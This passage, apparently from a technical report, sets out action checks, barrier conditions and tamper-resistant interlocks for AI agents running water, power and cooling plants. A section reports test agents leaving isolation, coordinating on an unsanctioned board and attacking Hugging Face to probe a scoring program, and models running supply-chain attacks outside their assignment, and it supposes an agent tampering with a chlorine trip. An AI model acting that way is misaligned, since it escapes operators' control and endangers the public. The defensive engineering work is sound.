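Let h be a measure of how far the plant is from danger, positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. The condition is

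dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. In words, the plant may move towards the limit no faster than a fixed fraction of the remaining distance per hour. The closer it gets, the slower it must go, and at the limit itself it may not move any closer. The general theory also allows other functions of h in place of α × h, as long as they are zero at the limit and grow with h.

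For the tank, h is the level minus 1.5 m. Suppose the engineers choose an α of 0.5 per hour. At a level of 2.0 m, the tank is half a metre above its minimum, so the level may fall by no more than 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25 m an hour. The tank has an area of 1,000 square metres, so 0.25 m an hour is 250 cubic metres an hour. With an inflow of 1,000, the pumps may deliver at most 1,250. Written as a rule for the gateway, this is

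pumping ≤ inflow + 500 × (level − 1.5)

A request for 1,500 is outside the agent's own range, so a person has to approve it first. The check still applies after the approval. The table shows what happens to the request at different levels.

| Tank level | Fastest permitted fall | Highest permitted pumping | Result of a request for 1,500 m³ an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 1.25 m an hour | 2,250 m³ an hour | Accepted |
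| 2.5 m | 0.5 m an hour | 1,500 m³ an hour | Accepted |
| 2.0 m | 0.25 m an hour | 1,250 m³ an hour | Cut to 1,250 |
| 1.6 m | 0.05 m an hour | 1,050 m³ an hour | Cut to 1,050 |
| 1.5 m | None | 1,000 m³ an hour | Cut to 1,000 |

Without the check, pumping at 1,500 takes a full tank to its minimum in seven hours. With the check, the level still falls to 2.5 m in the first five hours, but the check then gradually reduces the pumping. The level is about 1.87 m at seven hours and keeps falling more and more slowly, without reaching 1.5 m.

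The choice of α is a compromise. At 2 per hour, the check would not change the request for 1,500 until the level fell below 1.75 m. That would give the agent more freedom but the works less time to deal with anything the calculation omitted.

The gateway also has to keep applying the rule to orders it has already accepted. Suppose the agent orders a pumping rate of 1,250 when the tank level is 2.0 m, and then crashes. The order was fine when the agent gave it, but if the pumps continue at that rate, the tank reaches its minimum two hours later.

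A barrier check interferes less than Simplex. Simplex removes the agent's control of the pumps altogether, while a barrier check sends the permitted command closest to the one the agent requested. Barrier checks work well for quantities that approach a limit gradually. For the chlorine dose, where overdosed water starts flowing to the town within minutes, a fixed range is simpler and just as good.

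### Simulating the next failure on a grid

Opening a circuit breaker is all-or-nothing, so the check can't reduce it slightly. Grid engineers instead simulate the result and what would happen if a component then failed. Under the N−1 criterion, the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any one component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator.

Suppose three identical lines carry 600 megawatts (MW) from a power station to a city. Each carries 200 MW and can carry up to 400. An agent wants to open one line so that a crew can work on it. The other two would then carry 300 MW each, which is within their limits, so a check of only those flows would accept the order. But the check should refuse it, because if one of the two remaining lines then failed, the last would have to carry all 600 MW, and its protective relay would probably disconnect it. If the agent first arranged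 for other power stations to supply 200 MW of the city's demand, the lines would carry only 400 MW in total, which one line could carry alone, and the check could accept the order.

On a grid with 2,000 components, the check has to simulate the grid once after the switching action and then 2,000 more times, each with a different component lost. Every step of a plan has to leave the grid in an acceptable state, so a ten-step plan needs about 20,000 simulations, which is practical for a computer. Testing every pair of losses would take about two million simulations per step, so engineers usually restrict such tests to the pairs they consider credible.

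An N−1 check would also be stricter than Mansutti and colleagues' benchmark, because it would test every repair against the grid's full limits, including voltage limits, before anyone carried it out.

*GURU* (2026) proposes a general version of this arrangement for automating mission-critical engineering and operations. AI agents suggest actions, validated programs such as physics solvers do the trusted calculations, and a rules engine decides between them.

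### Google's cooling system and its successors

Google tried checking an AI system's actions in its own data centres in the 2010s. In 2016 the company built a system that recommended settings for fans, chillers and other cooling equipment, and operators entered the settings by hand. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, who led the project, recalled that the operators had grown tired of checking their e-mail every 15 minutes for instructions.

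In August 2018 Google announced that its AI now directly controlled the cooling at several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the process. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits written by the operators. It then sends the chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can exit AI control at any time, which returns the site to its conventional rules.

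The autonomous system cut cooling energy by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the earlier recommendation system had saved about 40%. Gasparik and colleagues say they deliberately kept the autonomous system within a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings. The ten-point difference is a poor measure of how much energy saving was given up for safety, because the 40% came from a pilot at a couple of data centres.

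Even the 40% figure is disputed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised it in 2018 because it had not been peer reviewed and nobody could reproduce it. The same researchers documented a 17.9% cut in cooling costs at Google's data centres using model predictive control, a more conventional method. The Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls Google's 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that such savings figures are not always directly comparable.

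There is also disagreement about what kind of AI Google used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, but engineers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describe a later reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. This makes little difference to the safety design, because the local control system checks each instruction the same way, whatever kind of program produced it.

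*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes that later algorithm much more fully. The researchers tested it for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

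The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their results. An action limit might be the lowest permitted pump speed, which a program can enforce with certainty by never sending a lower value. Staying within a limit on results, such as the highest permitted water temperature, depends on how the plant responds, so the AI had to predict whether its settings would break one. Every five minutes, it generated 100,000 combinations of settings that met the action limits. It used a pessimistic prediction to discard those likely to break a limit on results. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest expected energy use, though it sometimes tried another to learn from the outcome. The building's own control system then ran its safety checks and could change the settings before passing them on.

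The AI met the limits on results most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Both broke some limits, partly because people had set them too tight. This record is reasonable for air conditioning, where a slightly warm shopping centre harms nobody, but it would not be good enough for chlorine. The owners of the works should therefore write limits that are dangerous to break as limits on actions wherever they can.

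In Mylonas and colleagues' Greek grid assistant, the rules that held in every run were limits checked before each action was carried out. But such limits can't help when no permitted action would prevent a shutdown, as in some of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios.

Few data-centre operators seem ready to follow Google. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 owners and operators for *Global Data Center Survey 2026* and found that they trusted AI most with lower-risk work such as analysing sensor data. Dubie reported for Network World that only 31% trusted it to control equipment settings and 16% were comfortable with automated configuration changes.

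### When no permitted action is left

Luo and colleagues also found that some combinations of the building managers' limits contradicted one another and left the AI with no permitted action. The managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance in mathematical form. The engineers had to work out with them which limits were necessary.

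The same thing can happen at the water works. Delivery must not fall below 700 cubic metres an hour, because the small dosing pump could then overdose the water. Suppose the tank is at 2.0 m and the inflow drops to 400 cubic metres an hour. The barrier condition then limits delivery to 400 + 250 = 650, so every order breaks one of the two limits. A gateway that refused every order would leave the pumps at their last setting, perhaps 1,200, which is worse than either 650 or 700.

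The owners have to decide in advance which limit to relax when limits conflict. Here it should probably be the barrier condition. At 700 an hour the tank falls by 0.3 m an hour, so an operator has an hour and forty minutes before the level reaches 1.5 m, while an overdose would reach the town much sooner. Before the agent starts work, engineers can search for such conflicts by running the check for every combination of tank level, inflow and request, and listing any that leave no permitted order.

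### Wrong sensors and missing physics

An action check relies on measurements, so a faulty sensor can lead it to approve an unsafe action. For example, if the tank gauge sticks at 4 m while the real level is 2.0 m, the check accepts a request for 1,500, and the tank reaches its minimum level an hour later. The agent used the same gauge, so it had no reason to request less.

Small errors are easier to handle. If the gauge may be wrong by 0.1 m in either direction, the check can subtract 0.1 m from every reading. At a reading of 2.0 m, this lowers the highest permitted pumping only slightly, from 1,250 to 1,200. Sensors can also drift. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, the temperature sensors on the chillers gradually moved away from the one on the shared pipe, then jumped when somebody recalibrated them. The AI learned to correct for some of this drift. A fixed limit can't do that, so the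 agent's estimate may sometimes be better than the one used to check it, but this is a bad reason to let the agent correct the check's readings.

The calculation also depends on a model of the plant. The rule for the tank assumes that water leaves only through the delivery pumps. Suppose an outlet pipe cracks before the flow meter and loses 300 cubic metres an hour. At a level of 2.0 m, the check would still allow pumping at 1,250 cubic metres an hour and would then reduce the rate as designed. Every command would pass the check, but the tank would reach its minimum after about 73 minutes.

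The works can detect both the stuck gauge and the leak by comparing the measured level with the predicted one. With the stuck gauge and the pumps at 1,500, the level should fall by about 8 cm in ten minutes, but the reading doesn't change. With the leak, the level should fall by about 4 cm in the same time, but it falls by 9 cm. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) builds a similar idea into the Simplex architecture. It includes a monitor for uncertainty, and the decision logic can switch controllers based on the monitor's output, as well as when the plant nears the edge of its safe range.

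Switching to the back-up would only partly offset the leak. The back-up pumps out 900 cubic metres an hour and another 300 leak out through the crack, while only 1,000 flow in, so the level would still fall by 0.2 m an hour. The staff would gain about two hours to find the crack. The proof that the back-up could never let the level fall was correct, but it assumed that the tank doesn't leak.

If engineers can roughly estimate their uncertainty about the plant, they can include it in the check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends real-time reachability, which calculates future plant behaviour while the system is running and switches controllers if the plant could become unsafe. Suppose the inflow over the next hour could be anywhere from 800 to 1,000. Pumping 1,500 would then lower the tank by 0.5 to 0.7 m. From 2.3 m, the level would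 end between 1.6 and 1.8 m, so the check accepts the order. From 2.1 m, it could fall to 1.4 m, so the check rejects the order, even though it would be harmless if the inflow stayed near 1,000. The check will reject more harmless orders when engineers know less about the plant.

### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

A check that tests commands one at a time can miss the harm they do together. Suppose the agent switches the delivery pumps between 700 and 1,200 cubic metres an hour every seven minutes. Both values are within its range, and the tank level barely changes because the average is 950. But each sudden change sends a pressure wave through the pipes, and 200 waves a day could crack an old main. An agent could do this without malice, for example by responding to an electricity price that hovers around a threshold.

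A rate limit prevents sudden jumps. If the pumping rate may change by no more than 100 cubic metres an hour in any ten minutes, going from 900 to 1,200 takes 20 minutes. The agent can plan for that on an ordinary morning, because the town wakes up at about the same time every day. It could be too slow in an emergency, so the back-up controller and the operator need a way to change the rate faster.

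The rate limit still allows a lot of pointless movement, since 100 every ten minutes is 14,400 a day. A cumulative limit caps the daily total. Going from 700 to 1,200 and back for both the morning and the evening peak adds up to 2,000, so a limit of 3,000 a day would allow normal operation but stop the agent soon after it began to oscillate.

The tank also needs a cumulative limit, because the barrier condition alone would not stop the agent from using up the town's fire reserve every evening. If the agent may draw the tank down by no more than 2,000 cubic metres in 24 hours, it cannot take a full tank below 3 m. The 24 hours should be a moving window, because if the count restarted at midnight, the agent could use up one allowance just before midnight and start on the next just after.

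Each of these limits guards against a particular kind of harm that somebody foresaw. Luo and colleagues needed 83 limits for each cooling plant and adjusted some of them during the experiments. A waterworks would probably go through the same process, and its engineers should expect the agent to find a few harmful patterns they missed. Logging every command that the check alters or refuses would help them notice these patterns. If the check suddenly intervenes ten times a day instead of once a week, something has changed in the agent or the plant.

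### Three thousand sites at once

The checks so far protect one site from its own agent. Suppose 3,000 sites across Europe, such as pumping stations, cold stores and factories, run the same agent, and each can shift 1 MW of electricity use. When the price of electricity drops at two in the morning, every agent starts its machines at once, adding 3,000 MW of demand. Every local check passes, because each site and its cable can easily handle 1 MW.

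Together the sites add 3,000 MW of demand in a few seconds. European Union rules require the grid of continental Europe to withstand a sudden imbalance of that size, in either direction. The agents would use up the whole design margin on a night when no equipment had failed. If a power station producing 1,000 MW failed in the same minute, the grid would face an imbalance a third larger than the one it was built for.

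The local checks fail here because they rely on an assumption that their designers may never have written down. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from explicit assumptions about its surroundings. At each of these sites, the assumption would be that the neighbours are not doing the same thing at the same time, which is reasonable for 3,000 human operators with different habits but false for 3,000 copies of one model that respond to the same price.

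Besides the price, a faulty update or the same forged message could set off all the agents together. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence there is to use different designs. Sha's 2001 article emphasises simplicity instead. According to Foo's slides about it, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a simple and reliable core does more for reliability than diversity does. Both points can be right. A simple check is worth more to a single site than a second complicated agent, but even a simple check can contain a mistake, and if thousands of sites use the same check, they would all have that mistake.

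The simplest remedy is to spread the actions out. If each site waits a random time of up to 15 minutes before a large change, the same 3,000 MW arrives at about 200 MW a minute, which gives the grid's automatic controls time to adjust the power stations. A rate limit that makes each site take 15 minutes over its 1 MW has the same effect. The local check has to enforce the delay or rate limit, because if the agents enforced it themselves, a fault that reached every agent could remove it from all of them.

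Spreading out the actions slows the change but does not reduce it. If the size of the change also matters, the sites need coordination. A grid operator could release 300 MW of changes every five minutes, so that 300 sites start at a time and the last group starts after 45 minutes. Every site then depends on one more system, which can fail or be attacked. If a site loses contact with that system, the local check should hold the site's consumption where it is, because a rule such as "return to normal" would make thousands of sites change their load together.

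Each site could also measure the grid's frequency and refuse to increase its demand when the frequency is low. This needs no communication, but the threshold must differ from site to site so that sites don't all respond at once. Germany once required many solar installations to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule was sensible for a single installation, but solar power grew until a dangerous amount of generation would have disconnected at the same moment. The government had hundreds of thousands of installations refitted.

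## Keeping the interlock out of the agent's reach

The action check at the water works is a program, and the chlorine trip probably contains one too. Anyone who can change those programs can remove the protection. Engineers designed most interlocks to protect against accidents, such as a signaller's lapse of memory or a stuck gauge, in which nobody tampers with the interlock. A capable agent might tamper with it, and so might an attacker who steers the agent. If so, an interlock that guards against an AI operator has to be out of reach of anyone deliberately trying to change it.

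The risk calculation for the trip depends heavily on this. With a test every three months, the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0011, and the works meets its target of 0.0001 overdoses a year. But the 0.0011 covers only parts that wear out or break. Let q be the chance that whoever or whatever gives a dangerous order has also disabled the trip. The chance that the trip fails when needed is then

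q + (1 − q) × 0.0011

About 0.073 dangerous orders a year get past the controller's own limit, so the highest tolerable failure chance is 0.0001 / 0.073, or 0.00137. That leaves about 0.00027, or one in 3,700, for q. Nobody can measure such a small probability for an agent, and a competent attacker would push it close to one. The owners have to keep q small by how they build and maintain the trip.

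### The Triton attack

In August 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system at Petro Rabigh, a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), their malware, Triton, tried to disable the system by reprogramming its controllers' firmware. A check of the code failed, and the system shut the process down safely. The shutdown prompted the investigation that uncovered the malware. E&E News reported that the plant stayed down for more than a week.

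The controllers, which Schneider Electric sells as Triconex, had a physical key switch on the front. Somebody can change a controller's logic over the network when the key is at "program", but not when it is at "run". Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a finding by the security company Dragos that the switch was at "program" during the attack. The safety system was also connected to the plant's operations network, against best practice. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, somebody had left six controllers at "program" on a Friday evening when nobody had approved any changes. The podcast's guess is that the operators didn't want to repeat the ten-minute walk from the control room.

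After the attack, Schneider Electric told its customers to take the key out, lock it away, and isolate the safety controllers and their programming terminals from the rest of the plant. Both measures were cheap and had been available beforehand.

In the Triton attack, the plant stopped safely only because the intruders' code failed a check. Code that passed the check could have left the plant running without its protection, and the staff might not have known until the next test or emergency.

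The Triton attack is good evidence that programmable interlocks are vulnerable to deliberate tampering. That evidence doesn't apply to interlocks without a program, such as a dosing pump that is too small to overdose the water. The attack was hard to repeat elsewhere because each safety system is set up for its own process, and the intruders needed detailed knowledge of the one they attacked. An agent at the water works would start with much of such knowledge about its own plant, because it reads the manuals and maintenance records as part of its job.

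### Agents that went beyond their assignments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

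The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI models carried out attacks in a simulation without being asked to. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off during the Astra test.

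These agents were in hacking tests, not a control room, and breaking into things was part of the work. Nobody can use the 29.2% figure to estimate how often a dosing agent would tamper with a trip, but it would be wrong to dismiss the results.

An agent can stray from its assignment without anyone steering it, and a barrier between agents can fail even though its designers trusted it. The agents' interest in the scoring program is the closest parallel to an agent taking an interest in an interlock. Suppose the owners tell the agent at the works to keep the water flowing and the power bill low. The trip interrupts the flow whenever it stops the doser and the pumps, so an agent looking for ways to do better has a reason to look at the trip.

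An attacker who steers the agent doesn't need it to have any such reason. In the December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners list safety-process bypasses among the significant risks of putting AI into OT, and warn that someone who manipulates an AI system's data, model or software could get around functional safety measures. NIST's draft classification of such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), sorts them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the works could usefully do the same. A dishonest technician, for example, can both write a report that the agent will read and access the plant's network, while a dishonest supplier can only write the report.

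In zero trust guidance for defence-related OT, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster, and that putting AI into OT creates new points of attack, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The NSA published the guidance on 8 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*.

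Partial protection also works better against accidents than against intelligent opponents. Suppose there are 20 ways to reach the trip's settings, and an audit closes 19 of them. If a technician stumbles into one of the 20 at random, the audit has cut the risk by 95%. But an opponent who searches patiently will find the one that is left, so the audit does little more than delay them.

### Separate hardware, logins and keys

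The trip's logic unit has to be a separate device, because if the trip ran as a program on the gateway, anyone who compromised the gateway could compromise the trip too. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on 29 April with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, recommends separating control systems from safety systems so that an intruder in one can't compromise the other. Zero trust means giving no user or device access merely because it is already inside the network. Designers assume that an intruder has got in and try to limit what the intruder can do.

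Denying the agent's login permission to change the trip does little to protect it if the trip doesn't check who is sending commands. Many industrial protocols have no authentication, so anyone on the network can impersonate a device or send it a command. Secure versions have existed since the early 2000s, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026) reports that operators told CISA that upgrading a component to use one can cost as much as the component itself. For operators short of money, keeping the trip off the network is cheaper.

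For the equipment that must stay connected, the operators mostly wanted signing, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Hiding the contents with encryption matters less for a pump. CISA also considers signing safer to run, because an expired certificate need not stop the plant if the messages are still readable.

Separate logins matter for the same reason as separate computers. CISA advises owners not to connect the office's identity system directly to the one for OT, since an intruder who takes over a shared system can give himself access to both. At the works, the authorisation server issues the agent's tokens for the doser. The trip's logic unit should not accept any login that this server can create, because anyone who controlled the server could then control the trip.

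A physical lock is the strongest protection for the interlock, because software can't turn a key. CISA recommends multifactor authentication for changes to the firmware or logic of critical systems, and notes that physical access is already a common second factor in OT. But a key switch fails when people leave it in the wrong position because the right one is inconvenient, as happened in the Triton attack.

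Electrical engineers have long used trapped-key interlocks to deal with forgotten keys. The works could fit two locks that share a single key. The lock on the trip's cabinet releases the key only when the trip is active and nobody can reprogram it. The lock on the agent's connection to the gateway keeps the connection working only while the key is in it. To change the trip, a technician must first take the key from the gateway, which cuts the agent off. If he forgets to turn the trip back on, the agent stays off too, and somebody will notice within the hour. A second key would defeat the arrangement, so the owners must guard against copies.

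NIST has moved in a similar direction. It began revising its OT guide in January 2026, partly because the threats to OT had changed (NIST, *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026). According to NIST's announcement, the September draft of Revision 4 adds security architecture guidelines that focus on applying zero trust and protecting system management functions, which configure and update equipment. Changing the program that limits a dose is a management function, so an agent at the works that only needs to issue ordinary commands, such as setting the dose, does not need access to it.

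### Zones, conduits and one-way links

IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, gives owners a method for drawing these boundaries. Equipment with the same security needs is grouped into a zone, and traffic should pass between zones only through controlled channels called conduits. The part on risk assessment, IEC 62443-3-2, calls for owners either to give safety equipment its own zone or to treat everything in the shared zone as safety equipment. At the works, the second option would make the agent part of the safety system.

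The zones could look like this.

| Zone | What it contains | What may enter from outside the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Office | E-mail, purchasing, the agent that reads suppliers' reports | Ordinary internet traffic |
| Agent | The dosing agent and its copy of the archive | Forms with fixed fields from the office, and readings from the control zone |
| Control | Gateway, supervisory system, controllers | The agent's commands, through the gateway only, and new programs while an engineer has connected the workstation |
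| Engineering | The workstation that can reprogram controllers | Files that an engineer has checked and carried in |
| Safety | The trip's meter, logic unit and switch | Nothing over a network |

The engineering workstation gets its own zone because it must be able to change programs. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that an attacker who takes over such a workstation gains a route that the plant built on purpose, and the firewall will pass the attacker's commands because they are authorised. Since the agent never needs the workstation, the works can keep it unplugged except when an engineer is using it.

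IEC 62443 also grades protection by the attacker it should withstand. Security level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means and skill with industrial systems, and level 4 adds extensive resources and strong motivation. The owner of a small works might reasonably have chosen level 2, expecting that few skilled people would bother to attack it. A capable agent connected to the plant already has that skill, so level 3 looks like the sensible minimum for the boundary around the trip.

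Staff still want to see what the trip is measuring, so its readings can go out through a data diode, which carries data in only one direction. A common type has a light source on the sending side and a light detector on the receiving side, with no fibre coming back, so nobody can send a command to the trip through it, even with stolen passwords. At the works, the trip would send its chlorine readings through the diode to a program in the control zone, which would compare them with the other meter's readings. The receiver can't signal that a message was lost, so the trip would number each reading and send it several times.

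A diode can't sit between the agent and the doser because commands have to go to the doser and readings have to come back. That boundary depends on the gateway's software, which is weaker than a diode. This is acceptable as long as the trip behind the gateway doesn't depend on it.

A memory stick can bypass any network boundary, and CISA describes removable media as a significant way into isolated systems. CISA also warns that people bridge air gaps and misconfigure virtual networks, and it tells owners not to buy equipment that relies on isolation alone. Some owners never build a boundary. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports on recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office equipment. Owners also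 lose track of what they have. *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that by 30 September 2026, two years after the deadline, only seven of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices. An owner without a complete list cannot be sure what an agent added to the network can reach.

### Safeguards without software

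Cyber-informed engineering, an approach that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Department of Energy, starts from the physical damage an attacker could do and tries to eliminate it through design. Its preferred safeguards are often devices with no software to attack, such as the undersized dosing pump or a float switch in the tank that cuts power to the delivery pumps at 1.5 m through its own wire. Somebody has to climb up and move the float to change that level.

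Such devices are crude. The float switch would stop the pumps at 1.5 m even during a major fire, when the town might prefer to empty the tank, so it needs a manual override beside the tank that the agent can't operate. Floats also jam and contacts corrode, so technicians have to test the switch like any other trip.

The agent may also be able to get around a physical device without using the network. An agent that drafts purchasing plans could recommend a chlorine solution twice as strong as usual because it costs less per kilogram, and a busy buyer might agree. The small pump could then overdose the water. A technician can prevent this by testing a sample of every delivery before it goes into the storage tank, which takes a few minutes.

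These safeguards should include independent readings, because people can't step in if their screens are wrong. In April 2026, according to Eurasia Review, US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers had tampered with controllers' project files and altered what operators saw on their displays. The attacks disrupted operations and cost money, but the agencies did not report a catastrophic failure. An operator at the works who sees 2 mg/L on her screen can't tell from the screen whether somebody has changed the figure. A dial on the wall, wired directly to the trip's meter, gives her a second reading that doesn't pass through the supervisory system. A hand-held test kit gives her a third that doesn't depend on the meter.

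### Bypassing the trip for maintenance

This separation makes maintenance and recovery slower. Meters need cleaning, limits occasionally need changing, and a vendor's expert may be hundreds of kilometres away. When a faulty meter causes the trip to stop the doser and the pumps, somebody has to drive to the site at night to reset it, and the town may have no water in the meantime. An agent with access to the trip could diagnose the fault and restart the supply in a minute. Staff who find the rules too slow will also work around them, as they apparently did at Petro Rabigh.

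Better equipment removes part of the problem. If there are three chlorine meters and the trip acts when any two read too high, one faulty meter can't cut off the town's water, and one meter stuck at a low reading can't disable the trip. A technician can also remove one meter for cleaning while the other two keep measuring, with the logic set to trip if either reads too high. The logic unit and the switch would still be single devices, so some work would still require a bypass, a deliberate and temporary suspension of the trip.

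For access to OT in general, CISA recommends granting privileges only when someone needs them and for a limited time. Operators often do this already for vendors, whose remote connections work only during a set maintenance window. CISA also treats emergency access as non-negotiable and suggests short-lived, strictly audited "break-glass" accounts that staff can use when the normal procedure would be too slow. It warns that temporary access must be granted promptly, or people will build unofficial routes. CISA is writing about logins, but the same principles suit the bypass of a trip.

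Suppose a technician at the works has to replace the trip's logic unit. She asks for a two-hour bypass and gives the reason. The shift manager, who isn't doing the work, approves it. The technician takes the trapped key from the gateway, which disconnects the agent, and the doser's controller holds a fixed dose of 2 mg/L. When she turns the key in the trip's cabinet, a lamp comes on in the control room and a timer starts. An operator tests the water by hand every 15 minutes. After the replacement, the technician feeds the trip a false reading of 5 mg/L and checks that the doser and the pumps stop. She returns the key to the gateway only after this check. If the two hours run out first, an alarm sounds, and she needs a new approval to continue.

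The log of all this should go to a computer outside the control network with no connection back, as CISA advises for recordings of privileged sessions. Otherwise an intruder could bypass the trip and then delete the record of it.

A permanent change, such as a new trip limit, should go through a slower procedure than a bypass. CISA wants engineers, safety specialists, operators and maintenance staff to review each change to OT before a manager authorises it, and the owner to make a full backup immediately before and after the change. At the works, an engineer can compare the two backups of the trip's program. If the review approved one new number and the backups differ in two places, at least one of the differences was not approved.

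The agent can suggest a quiet hour for the work, find the right page of the manual and point out that a meter is drifting. But it shouldn't be able to request, approve or extend a bypass. The shift manager should also know which work orders the agent has written, because an agent that can't bypass the interlock itself can still send a technician to do it.

Disconnecting the agent is the most important step in the bypass procedure. If the agent kept dosing, even eight hours of bypass a year would make the works miss its target. If someone forgot to remove the bypass for a week while the agent was running, the trip would be off for 168 of the year's 8,760 hours. On average, that would add about 0.0014 overdoses, 14 times what the owners were willing to tolerate in the whole year.

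## What human approval can and cannot prevent

At the water works, the shift manager approves every bypass of the chlorine trip. The owners could go further and require a person to approve every action the agent takes. Most people think of this safeguard first, and the cyber agencies and EU law both call for some form of human oversight. But human oversight can take several forms, which differ in what happens when the person does nothing.

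Suppose the agent tries to raise the dose from 2.0 to 2.4 mg/L. If each action needs approval first, the gateway holds the order until the operator releases it, so the dose stays at 2.0 while she is on the telephone. If she instead supervises the agent and can interrupt it, the agent changes the dose itself, and the dose goes up if she is on the telephone and doesn't step in. If actions are reviewed afterwards, an engineer reads the log the next morning, when it is too late to recall the water, but he can still notice a pattern and tighten the agent's limits.

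Vendors can blur these differences. If an approval screen releases the order after 60 seconds without an answer, the operator is only supervising, however the button is labelled.

### The case for the operator

NERC published a white paper in November 2024 on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operation. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC surveyed and interviewed industry decision-makers and concluded that debating whether to use the technology was pointless because control rooms were already using it. NERC regards these systems as "support/aid tools", which leaves the decision with the operator. It says operators should be able to question a system's answers, and owners should not install one with a mindset that sees "humans as hazards".

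NERC notes that new technologies have often failed at first because their designers gave too little thought to how people would work with them. It expects AI to free some of the operators' attention for monitoring the grid, but warns that extra distractions and switching between tasks would use up that attention. An approval request every seven minutes would be such a distraction.

NERC's white paper covers narrow AI, systems built and trained for a specific job. An operator could not rely on a program that predicts solar generation to predict wind, for example. NERC also counts text generators such as GPT as narrow AI. An agent that reads reports, makes a plan and sends commands does much more than a forecasting tool, so NERC's advice applies to it only by extension. That extension seems reasonable, because the operator has more to question when an agent can do more.

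One good reason to keep a person in the decision is that she may know something no sensor records, such as that a contractor is digging beside the main this morning. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes some evidence that this kind of judgement helps. Researchers trained an algorithm on real data from the grid of eastern North America, and its average confidence in its own decisions was 85%. Human experts then gave their own confidence scores, which predicted behaviour of the model that its own scores had missed. This is modest support, because the article does not give the number of experts or cases, and the models have changed a great deal since 2024.

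Approval also makes a named person responsible for each decision, and it keeps operators in some contact with the process, although approving a dose does little to prepare them to choose one. Naming someone is valuable only if that person had a real chance to judge the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system over which she had little control. An operator who must approve 200 orders a day could easily end up in that position.

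### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electrical power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, and published its final report in March 2026.

Excess voltage caused the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids. At 12:32:00 the voltage began to rise at many points on the Spanish grid. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation, and another 1,655 MW followed within 21 seconds. The lost power stations had been keeping the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more disconnections. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal fell out of step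 with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first major disconnection, the system had collapsed.

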